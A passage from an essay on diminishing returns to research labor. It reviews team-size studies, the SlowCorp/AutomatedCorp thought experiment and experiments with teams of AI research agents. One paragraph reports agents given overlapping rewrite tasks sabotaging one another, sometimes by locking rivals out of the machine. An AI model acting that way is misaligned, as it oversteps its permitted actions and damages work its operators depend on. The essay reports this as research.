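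Only the wartime increases are large enough to distinguish between the two formulas, but nobody compared the Radiation Laboratory's output with that of a similar laboratory that had stayed small. The Radiation Laboratory's staff designed about a hundred different radar systems, so much of the growth went into running more projects at once. The number of systems doesn't show how much the growth sped up work on any one of them.

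The wartime figures also overstate how much the research workforce grew. Most of the physicists who joined the Radiation Laboratory left other research, and the laboratory had almost five years to find them work, organize them into groups and learn which projects were worth pursuing. A laboratory that started a thousand copies of an AI model for each of its researchers would increase its workforce by a factor ten times that of the Radiation Laboratory, and it might have only a few weeks to organize them.

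## The size of teams, laboratories and fields

A laboratory that starts 10,000 copies of an AI researcher has to decide how to group them. It could put them all on one project, or split them into a thousand groups of ten that hardly communicate. There is a lot of data on how the output of human research varies with the size of teams, laboratories and fields, but nobody has organized human science in both ways and compared the results.

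### Small teams and large ones

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that large teams tend to develop existing ideas, while small teams are more likely to disrupt them and open new lines of work.

They measured this with the *disruption index*, which scores a paper by how later papers cite it:

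D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. D is close to 1 if later researchers cite the paper without its references, and close to −1 if they always cite the two together. For example, in 1995 Wolfgang Ketterle's group made a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from sodium atoms, soon after another group had made one from rubidium. Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for the work, but later papers usually cite his group's paper alongside the rubidium result, so its D is −0.55.

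An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, and 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but those papers were seldom disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes.

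These odds are per paper, not per researcher. If every paper took each of its authors equally long, ten people working alone would write ten papers in the time a team of ten wrote one, and would produce far more highly cited papers. But people on large teams often spend only a small part of their time on each paper, and author lists don't show how much, so the data can't be used to estimate λ.

These findings are also weak evidence that team size causes the difference. Some of the difference comes from different scientists doing different kinds of work, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist. Even then, a scientist may pursue an odd idea with one colleague and join a large team for a project that everyone already believes in. Among papers that acknowledged money from major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than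 large ones, so small size alone is evidently not enough to make work disruptive. The pattern was also inconsistent in engineering and computer science, perhaps because the data covered only journals and those fields publish mostly at conferences.

### The dispute over the disruption index

The index may partly measure the length of a paper's reference list. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, 60 of them without citing any of its references, and another 100 cite only the references. D is (60 − 40) ÷ 200, or 0.1. If the paper had listed more references, 15 of those 60 papers might also have cited one of them, and another 200 papers might have cited only the references. D would then be (45 − 55) ÷ 400, or −0.025, although the paper's contribution would be the same.

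Larger teams cite more references. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. The disruption index D then rose with team size instead of falling. They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. The mean of this index across papers rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. When a recognized breakthrough is paired with an ordinary paper, the new index scores the breakthrough higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list of breakthroughs. D does so 26% to 79% of the time.

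Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied the same month that the new index can hardly give a famous paper a negative score. If N later papers cite a paper, a of them also cite a particular reference, and b cite only that reference, the score is

(N − 2a) ÷ (N + b)

For a paper with 1,000 citations and a reference with 200, the score is at least (1,000 − 400) ÷ 1,000, or 0.6, even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper. Most references have few citations, so they raise the average. Ketterle's paper goes from −0.55 on D to +0.61 on the new index. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with a negative D, 106 have a positive score on the new index. The new index may pick out breakthroughs so well partly because they tend to have many citations.

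Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equal numbers of references. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were still more likely than solo authors to write papers among the 5% with the lowest D. This is better evidence than a comparison that deletes references, because it doesn't alter the data. But it shows only that large teams produce more work that strongly develops existing ideas. They could also produce more of the most disruptive work. So the 2019 study's claim about large teams looks sounder than its claim about small ones.

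Similar problems affect the claim that science as a whole is becoming less disruptive. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported a steep decline, using 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents. If a database is missing a paper's references, B and R are both zero and D is automatically 1. Older records are more likely to have such gaps, which can make older science look more disruptive than it was. Holst and colleagues argue that these records explain the reported decline, and Petersen and colleagues point to the growing length of reference lists. Park and colleagues maintain that a decline remains without the faulty records.

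### Why teams grow, and what it costs them

According to *Pandora's Box* (2023), a digest of recent research, one of the explanations Park and colleagues considered for the decline was the growing *burden of knowledge*. The idea comes from a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones, whose later model of research tasks treats slow tasks as bottlenecks. As knowledge accumulates, people have to learn more before they can add to it. They respond by studying longer and specializing more narrowly, so they need colleagues who know the rest. Jones found that inventors were making their first invention at a later age, specializing more and working in larger teams.

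If Jones is right, teams grow partly because problems have become harder, so comparing large and small teams also means comparing different problems. A team of ten may produce less per person than a team of two and still be the smallest team that could have done the work. This reason for working in teams would apply less to an AI model that has already studied every specialty.

Members of larger teams spend more time coordinating. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of the people who train them, and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for a team of 10, 4,950 for a team of 100 and almost 50 million for a team of 10,000.

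Suppose everyone on a team works 40 hours a week and spends 15 minutes of that time with each colleague. The team's total time for other work is greatest with about 80 people, at 1,620 hours a week. A team of 160 has only 40 hours left in total, because its members spend nearly the whole week talking to each other.

Brooks admitted that the law was an outrageous oversimplification, and he based it mostly on experience with software. It also covers only projects that are already late, where newcomers have little time to make up for the time spent training them. Large organizations avoid most of the 50 million conversations by arranging people in layers. If 10,000 researchers form groups of ten, each group sends one member to a group of ten representatives, and so on upward, only 49,995 pairs need to talk, about a thousandth as many. But a finding may then have to pass through six people to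 reach the researcher who could use it, any of whom may not see why it matters.

### Output by size of laboratory

Laboratories are easier to study than teams, because each has a known staff and publishes many papers. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked the leaders of life-science groups in British universities how many people they employed, and counted the papers each group had published in the previous five years. They had usable answers from 398 groups, which averaged 7.3 members including the leader.

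The number of papers a group published rose with its size to the power of 0.57, so a group twice as large would publish 48% more papers, or 26% fewer per member. Someone who treated 0.57 as λ would predict 51 times the output from a thousand times the researchers.

However, Cook and colleagues found that a straight line described the relationship between group size and number of papers about as well as the curves they tried. On that line, a leader alone produces about 10 papers in five years, and each additional member adds about 1.9, whether the group is small or large.

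| Group size, with leader | Papers in five years | Papers per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 2.3 |

Papers per person fall as a group grows because the leader's contribution is spread over more people. Two groups of ten publish 54.4 papers, 8.2 more than one group of twenty, entirely because they have a second leader in place of an ordinary member. Members show no sign of getting in each other's way in groups of up to about 30, the largest in the study.

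Successful leaders attract more money and students, so a group may be large because it publishes a lot, which would make additional members look more productive than they are. Citations per paper rose only slightly with group size, so larger groups did not make up for publishing fewer papers per member by writing much better ones.

Studies of grant money give similar results. Cook and colleagues report that Jeremy Berg, a former director at the NIH, found that laboratories published more as their NIH funding rose to about $750,000 a year, and less beyond that. They point out that Berg gave no statistical evidence for a peak, and think the data show only that output depends weakly on funding. A study of Canadian grants by Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie (2013) also found that output rose less than proportionally with funding. However, the return per dollar depends on what leaders cost.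 Cook and colleagues calculate that a group's output would rise in proportion to its total cost if each other member cost a fifth as much as the leader.

The evidence for diminishing returns in research is mixed. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews 51 studies of how output varies with size. Among the team-level studies that reached a single conclusion, three found diminishing returns, three increasing and three constant. At the level of universities and institutes, nine of thirteen studies found increasing returns. This may be because large universities can share expensive equipment among more people, but it may also be because good universities tend to grow.

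If laboratories are short of leaders, the effect of adding AI copies depends heavily on whether those copies can lead. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader divides a fixed amount of attention among projects. In the paper's main example, output is proportional to the amount of work other than leadership, raised to the power of 0.6, so a thousand times as much of that work gives 63 times the output. If the number of equally good leaders also rose a thousandfold, output would too. The exponent of 0.6 is an assumption, but the model shows that a shortage of people who can choose projects and judge results could lower estimates of λ, as a shortage of chips can.

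### When whole fields grow

Researchers in a field have limited time to read one another's work. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers in a year, citations concentrate on papers that are already well known. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the least-cited half fell from 44% to about 20%.

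The most-cited papers also become harder to displace as a field grows. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's. With 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by how it relates to work they already know, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. They also suggest that when many new ideas arrive at once, the ideas compete for attention before any has had time to spread.

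Chu and Evans also used the disruption index. The last column below multiplies their percentages by the number of papers.

| Papers in the field per year | Share with D above 0 | Share among the most disruptive 5% | Highly disruptive papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers therefore has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.42 overall, but only 0.22 for the last tenfold increase. These exponents resemble low estimates of λ, but they describe papers rather than researchers, and they depend on an index that may fall simply because reference lists get longer.

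Large fields are often old, and an older field may have settled on a few classic papers because they are right. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans say that they can't directly rule this out. When they control for subject and year, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging does. The raw figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so field size by itself may account for little more than a third of that. In electrical engineering, however, the same authors cited the most famous papers more often when the field was larger. This favors an effect of size, because newcomers with different habits can't explain all of the change.

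Topics can also be neglected for more practical reasons than a lack of attention. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists still ignore highly promising human genes that they already have the technology to study. Possible reasons include missing reagents, funders' preferences and career risks for young scientists. AI copies would also find it easier to work on subjects that already have data and tools.

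### What happened when scientists started using AI

Scientists who use AI have already become faster without their fields hiring more people. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. Their teams were 19% smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior members.

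The AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used a language model to map papers so that those on similar topics lie close together. Samples of AI papers spanned a range 4.63% smaller than samples of other papers did. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less than papers that built on the same non-AI paper, so more researchers may have been doing overlapping work without noticing.

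This comparison doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics, because someone who publishes three times as many papers can explore more topics in total even if each batch is a little less varied. Hao and colleagues also could not establish that AI caused the narrowing. Scientists used AI most where data were plentiful, so the available data may have determined both what they studied and whether they used AI. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, not language models.

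*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports a larger difference. In most fields, the five most popular topics' share of papers is about 20 percentage points higher among AI-based papers than among other papers. But papers on popular topics can still be original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that papers using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations.

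Evidence from the years since ChatGPT appeared does not show a general narrowing of research topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. An apparent drop in biomedicine came largely from standard passages about licensing and authors' roles, which made papers on different subjects look alike.

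In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 authors, mainly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, and papers became less concentrated in a few topics. AI may have contributed little to these changes, because authors whose writing showed more signs of AI had already explored more before 2022. These studies follow people who use AI as a tool and still choose their own subjects, so they provide little evidence about how varied the ideas of AI agents working by themselves would be.

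Faster work can also change how thoroughly researchers develop each project. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) model a researcher who spends time finding a promising project and then decides how long to develop it. Suppose a project is worth 10 points after one month of development and 12 after two. If finding it takes five months, the researcher does better to develop it for two months, which yields about 1.71 points per month of total work, than for one, which yields about 1.67. If AI cuts the search to one month, the researcher does better to stop after one month of development, which yields 5 points per month, than after two, which yields 4. In the model, researchers develop their projects more thoroughly only if AI speeds up that later development.

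A laboratory that ranks its copies by results per week would create the same incentive. In alignment research, somebody might use the extra month to check whether a method still works on a different model.

### Organizing 10,000 researchers

When the 2019 study of teams came out, Evans recommended in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts", as a venture capitalist would. That advice goes further than the evidence, because researchers dispute whether small teams are more disruptive. It is still sensible when nobody knows which approach will work, because a group of ten that fails takes up only a thousandth of the workforce.

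A single project suits work that has a known goal and parts that people can test separately, such as growing penicillin in tanks. Even then, its planners must divide the work so that very few of the roughly 50 million possible pairs among 10,000 researchers need to talk.

The laboratory data give little reason to worry about whether a group has five members or twenty. The number of leaders probably matters more. A thousand groups of ten copies need a thousand leaders. If copies can't be trusted to choose projects and judge results, then in a laboratory with 50 human scientists, each would have to direct 20 groups. The laboratory might do better with fewer, larger groups, or with fewer copies.

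Completely separate groups would also repeat each other's work. A thousand groups that each wrote one paper a week would produce 52,000 a year, as many as some of the largest fields in Chu and Evans's data, where it was hard for new ideas to get noticed. Copies can read much faster than people, but the people who decide what to pursue next would still read at human speed.

An arrangement between the two extremes would give small groups different directions and keep them apart at first, so that they don't all follow the first promising result. The groups would share records of failed experiments, and other researchers would rerun the best results before the laboratory assigned more copies to pursue them. Wu and colleagues found that large teams' successes often built on earlier successful work by small teams. That fits this sequence, but it doesn't prove that planning research this way would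 speed it up.

The checking would slow research by less than the share of researchers assigned to it. If a tenth of the 10,000 researchers only compare and rerun other groups' results, the remaining 9,000 work at 95% of the original pace when λ is 0.5, and at 97% when λ is 0.3. The more crowded the research is, the less a laboratory's progress slows when it moves people to checking.

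## How AI copies differ from additional human scientists

Most estimates of the returns to research labor come from studies of people, and some causes of diminishing returns among people have little to do with research itself. Doubling the number of scientists in a field requires finding and training them, outbidding other employers and creating posts. A laboratory that starts another thousand copies of a model avoids most of these difficulties. But the copies think alike, which becomes a bigger disadvantage as their number grows.

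### Recruits, training, pay and posts

The problem of weaker recruits, which Ekerdt and Wu studied, does not arise with AI copies, because every copy is equally able. Copies also need very little training, since a laboratory trains its model only once, whereas the burden of knowledge keeps lengthening a scientist's education. But a copy starts without knowledge of the project it joins. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Each session began with no memory of the project, so the agents spent significant time working out its current state. A laboratory therefore replaces years of training for each scientist with a much shorter orientation, repeated thousands of times.

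Rising pay and scarce academic posts limit the number of human scientists but not the number of AI copies, though the price of chips might. Adding copies worsens the shortage of people to judge the results. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a subject and told them to keep making useful progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but expect a full review to take months. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), found the same imbalance between producing results and checking them at every stage of research, from ideas to finished papers.

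Human scientists competing for credit often hide unfinished work from rivals, and several groups may solve the same problem when one would have been enough. AI copies have no careers to protect, so a laboratory can have them share everything, including failures. But rival laboratories still race each other for credit. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted proofs for two related systems the day before, after working toward the same result with AI agents for about a year. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding agent.

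Copies can also come into conflict when credit is not at stake. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents had instructions to rewrite the same program in different languages, and none knew about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another, sometimes by locking rivals out of the machine. With the Mythos 5 model, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models either ended by force or never settled. A laboratory can prevent such conflict more easily than a race between scientists because it writes the agents' instructions.

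### Communication between copies

Communication takes less time among AI copies than among human scientists, but it still adds overhead. A copy can read a colleague's entire record in minutes, and copies can exchange files without meetings. However, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organizing a team and found that coordination overhead ranged from 58% to 515%. Brooks's warning that adding programmers to a late project makes it later seems to apply to agents too. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), efficiency did not rise in proportion to the number of agents, though a structured team controlled the overhead better.

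AI copies with the same weights can have different information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts so that the ones all four agents had favored the wrong option. To choose correctly, agents had to volunteer what only they knew and take seriously what the others volunteered. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

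Larger projects have a similar problem. When Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, the share of proposed changes accepted into the shared program fell as teams grew, most steeply for the two oldest models. Agents running two newer models completed most of their changes, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Only agents running the latest model, Sonnet 5, both shared files and got their changes accepted. Estimates of the work lost to communication in one generation of models may therefore be too high for the next.

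### Duplicated work

Of the causes of diminishing returns, duplicated work is the one that grows when the added workers are AI copies. Two scientists given the same instructions usually start with different approaches because they have had different teachers and failures. Two copies differ only in what they have read since training and in the random variation of their output. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first code branch the same name. When each agent in a group could build anything impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to one another.

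The AARs in Wen and colleagues' trial also converged on a few directions. In Carlini's project, every agent that tried to compile the Linux operating system ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini found a way to divide the work by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, which left each agent with different files and bugs.

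Sharing notes does not reliably keep AI agents from duplicating work or proposing similar ideas. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that duplicated each other's work on two features within 13 minutes. In the first case, neither could yet see the other's attempt. In the second, one had announced its plan in a shared note that the other had not reread. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) found that a shared memory stops agents from rediscovering the same facts but doesn't make their proposals more varied.

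Agents seem to work better when they have different roles. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to speed up programs that run on AI chips. Agents with specialized roles and shared results produced programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents working independently. In all seven comparisons, the specialized agents also beat agents that shared results but had no roles.

Agents also repeat themselves. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, gave the same budget to one agent, four separate agents and a team of four that could see each other's attempts. All three arrangements stalled as the agents' records of past attempts grew. On a programming contest problem, the team's edits shrank from about 150 lines to 30. Tan and colleagues then erased everything except the best solution and restarted the agents from there. Over the next 30 attempts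 per agent, the restarted team improved its score by 9.2% and spent less than a team that kept its memory, which improved by 1.4%. Each condition had only three runs, and the gains varied widely. Human laboratories don't have this option, because a scientist who has spent a year on a failing approach can't return to the problem as if for the first time.

### How alike AI research ideas are

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI research ideas with human papers. It covers 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer to supply chains. For each idea, an AI system read five related papers published between 2020 and 2025, then proposed a new research question and a way to study it. Tang and Yang combined five language models with five prompting methods. All the methods asked for novelty, and most let the system search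 for more papers. This produced 219,655 usable ideas.

Tang and Yang used a separate model to convert each idea into a list of numbers, with similar meanings placed close together. Within each area, they measured the average distance between pairs of ideas, and did the same for an equal number of the human papers that the AI systems had started from. The average was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5% closer together. The gap appeared in every field except mathematics.

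No prompting method closed the gap. The method that told the system to produce something unlike anything seen before gave the most similar ideas of the five methods. A stronger model didn't help either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range, about 11% below the human papers in its comparison, even though the other four models were much smaller ones with public weights. Ideas from two different models were on average 0.570 apart, so mixing models closed only about a third of the gap.

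It is hard to tell from the 7.5% gap how much work AI copies would duplicate. Suppose 1,000 copies produced only 13 distinct ideas, each about 77 times, and those 13 were as far apart as human papers. About 7.6% of pairs would be identical, so the average distance would be about 7.6% lower than for human papers. The same drop would occur if all 1,000 ideas were different but slightly closer together. The gap could also come partly from style, since thousands of scientists wrote the human papers and five models wrote the ideas.

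Two other results show more about what the copies lack. AI ideas were closer to the five starting papers than later human papers citing them were, with an average distance of 0.322 compared with 0.410. Also, 90.4% of AI ideas included a method that was not in the starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new research question. A laboratory could make good use of such researchers if it already knew which questions to ask, but otherwise it might get many answers to the wrong question.

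### Searching and checking

Similar thinking affects some kinds of work much more than others. The two calculations that follow are illustrations with invented inputs.

A laboratory can have many AI copies attempt the same problem and keep the best result. If the attempts are independent and their quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical attempt, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 standard deviations better. Here, making a hundred times as many attempts roughly doubles the advantage.

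Additional attempts are worth more if a few successes are enormously valuable, as may be the case in science. For example, if results twice as valuable are always a quarter as common, going from 10 attempts to 1,000 makes the best result about ten times as valuable.

Now suppose the normally distributed attempts have a correlation of 0.5. Half the variance comes from something all the copies share, such as a mistaken belief about which methods work, and half is particular to each attempt. Picking the best attempt can't improve the shared part. The other part has a variance of 0.5, so its standard deviation is √0.5, or 0.71. The gain from searching is therefore about 71% of what it would be with independent attempts, and the best of 1,000 attempts is 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical one instead of 3.2.

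In the second calculation, the copies judge whether a result is sound, and the laboratory averages their judgments. Independent errors tend to cancel, but shared ones don't. If r is the correlation between errors, N judgments are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. At r = 0.5, 1,000 judgments are worth 1,000 ÷ 500.5, or about two. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, borrow this formula from survey statistics, where people in one household tend to give similar answers. No number of judgments can be worth more than 1/r.

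| Copies | Best attempt, independent | Best attempt, correlation 0.5 | Value of judgments, independent | Value of judgments, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Shared errors among AI copies reduce the gain from search by less than a third, but they make 1,000 judgments worth only about two independent ones. After the first ten judges, the other 990 together add less than a fifth of one independent judgment.

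The search calculation also assumes that the laboratory can tell which attempt is best. A computer can often do this for code or formal proofs, but elsewhere the laboratory may have to rely on the copies' judgment. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), increasing a small model's attempts at each mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When a majority vote or a scoring model had to pick the answer, the share answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% with the method that improved most. A larger vote doesn't help if most copies favor the same wrong answer, because it makes that answer more likely to win.

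Models from different companies also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Training the same model again with a different random seed barely helped. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three strong models was still more accurate.

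People also share errors, but less than AI models do. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the panel was worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. The corresponding range for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between independently trained models can be a good way to select answers if their errors differ enough. A laboratory that runs only one model has to get that independence from another source, such as experiments, formal proofs or people.

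### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Nobody has run a laboratory with hundreds of thousands of fast AI researchers, so estimates of what one would achieve rest partly on intuition. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to discipline that intuition by asking what would happen if AI companies had less labor than they do now. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of labor. (An H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI.)

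| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix, after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents one calendar year of work by 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. That year is treated as 50 years of work, and AutomatedCorp has fewer chips so that the longer period doesn't increase its total computing power.

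Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. They argue that if losing that much labor slows research at least tenfold, gaining even more should speed it up by a similar factor. They conclude that AutomatedCorp would improve AI algorithms at least roughly 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is around 20 times. Someone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why more labor would stop helping just above today's level.

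The workforce grows 50-fold in one step but only 5-fold in the other, which is how Greenblatt and Lifland allow for crowding. This amounts to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000:

5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

They also assume that AutomatedCorp has solved the problem of its AIs having similar ideas. They acknowledge that AIs that each match the best human researcher could still do worse as a group because their thinking is too similar. If so, even an exponent of 0.3 could be too high.

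### Objections to the comparison

Adding labor may help less than losing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a farm that would grow far less wheat if it lost most of its water, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that today's companies are in this position. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without reaching a point where labor or chips alone held research back, so they see no reason why the present mix of the two should be special.

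A reader's comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* points out that the ratio of chips to researchers changed gradually, which gave companies time to adapt. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but uses methods designed for far fewer. A company that had always had that many would have automated its experiments and learned to train models in a day. It would be faster than SlowCorp, though still slower than NormalCorp. If so, some of SlowCorp's slowness comes from unsuitable methods, and AutomatedCorp would not get a corresponding speedup. This seems a serious problem for the tenfold figure, because nobody knows how a better-adapted SlowCorp would perform.

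Another objection, raised in a comment, is that large experiments could still be the bottleneck, because their number has not grown ten-million-fold. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. They estimate that this might mean giving up a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

Other readers doubt how much the extra labor would add. One thinks that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and therefore prefers a speedup estimate of 10 to 20. Another suspects that thinking longer about each experiment has steeply diminishing returns, which would weaken the case for faster researchers as well as for more of them.

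### What speed adds and what numbers add

Greenblatt and Lifland do not separate the effects of speed and numbers in their estimate, but their assumptions allow a rough split. Suppose that researchers who work 50 times as fast supply 50 times as much labor, and that 50 times as many researchers supply 3.2 times as much after accounting for crowding. The last two columns below apply the elasticity formula with computing power fixed, at the two ends of Forethought's range.

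| Change from NormalCorp | Effective labor | Research effort, σ = 0.83 | Research effort, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times the researchers | 3.2 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 50 times the speed | 50 times | 4.8 times | 7.1 times |
| Both | 162 times | 6.7 times | 12.7 times |

Most of the gain comes from speed. If the copies thought so much alike that the extra 196,000 added nothing, AutomatedCorp would still have 4.8 to 7.1 times NormalCorp's research effort. Without the extra speed, it would have less than twice NormalCorp's effort. Reaching a factor of 20 requires another advantage, such as the higher quality of AutomatedCorp's researchers, which this calculation leaves out.

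The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, and some allowance for better coordination and for handing easy tasks to weaker models, so only part of it comes from faster thinking. The calculation also leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for training runs.

A laboratory may be able to use the same chips to run either many AI researchers at human speed or fewer at a higher speed. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that one researcher at 50 times human speed needs about ten H100s, which could instead run about 50 researchers at human speed. The chips that run AutomatedCorp's 200,000 fast researchers could therefore run 10 million slow ones, or 2,500 times NormalCorp's staff. At a λ of 0.3, those 10 million would supply only about 10 times NormalCorp's effective labor, compared with 162 times for the fast ones. Running a model faster usually takes more chip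 time per token, so the laboratory would get fewer than 200,000 fast researchers from the same chips. But even 4,000 fast researchers, a fiftieth as many, would supply about five times as much effective labor as the 10 million slow ones.

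## Experiments with teams of AI researchers

AutomatedCorp is imaginary, but in 2026 several groups ran real teams of AI researchers and measured the teams' results. The teams were small, mostly between four and twelve copies, and worked on problems that a computer could score. Two of the studies were about alignment.

### Nine researchers and a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues had their AARs work on *weak-to-strong supervision*. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In the experiment, a small language model stands in for the people and supervises a larger one, and the AARs look for training methods that bring out as much of the larger model's ability as possible.

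The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and the larger model would answer 80% correctly if trained on the right answers. If a method gets the larger model to 75% by training it on the teacher's answers, the method scores 0.75. A method that leaves the larger model no better than its teacher scores 0.

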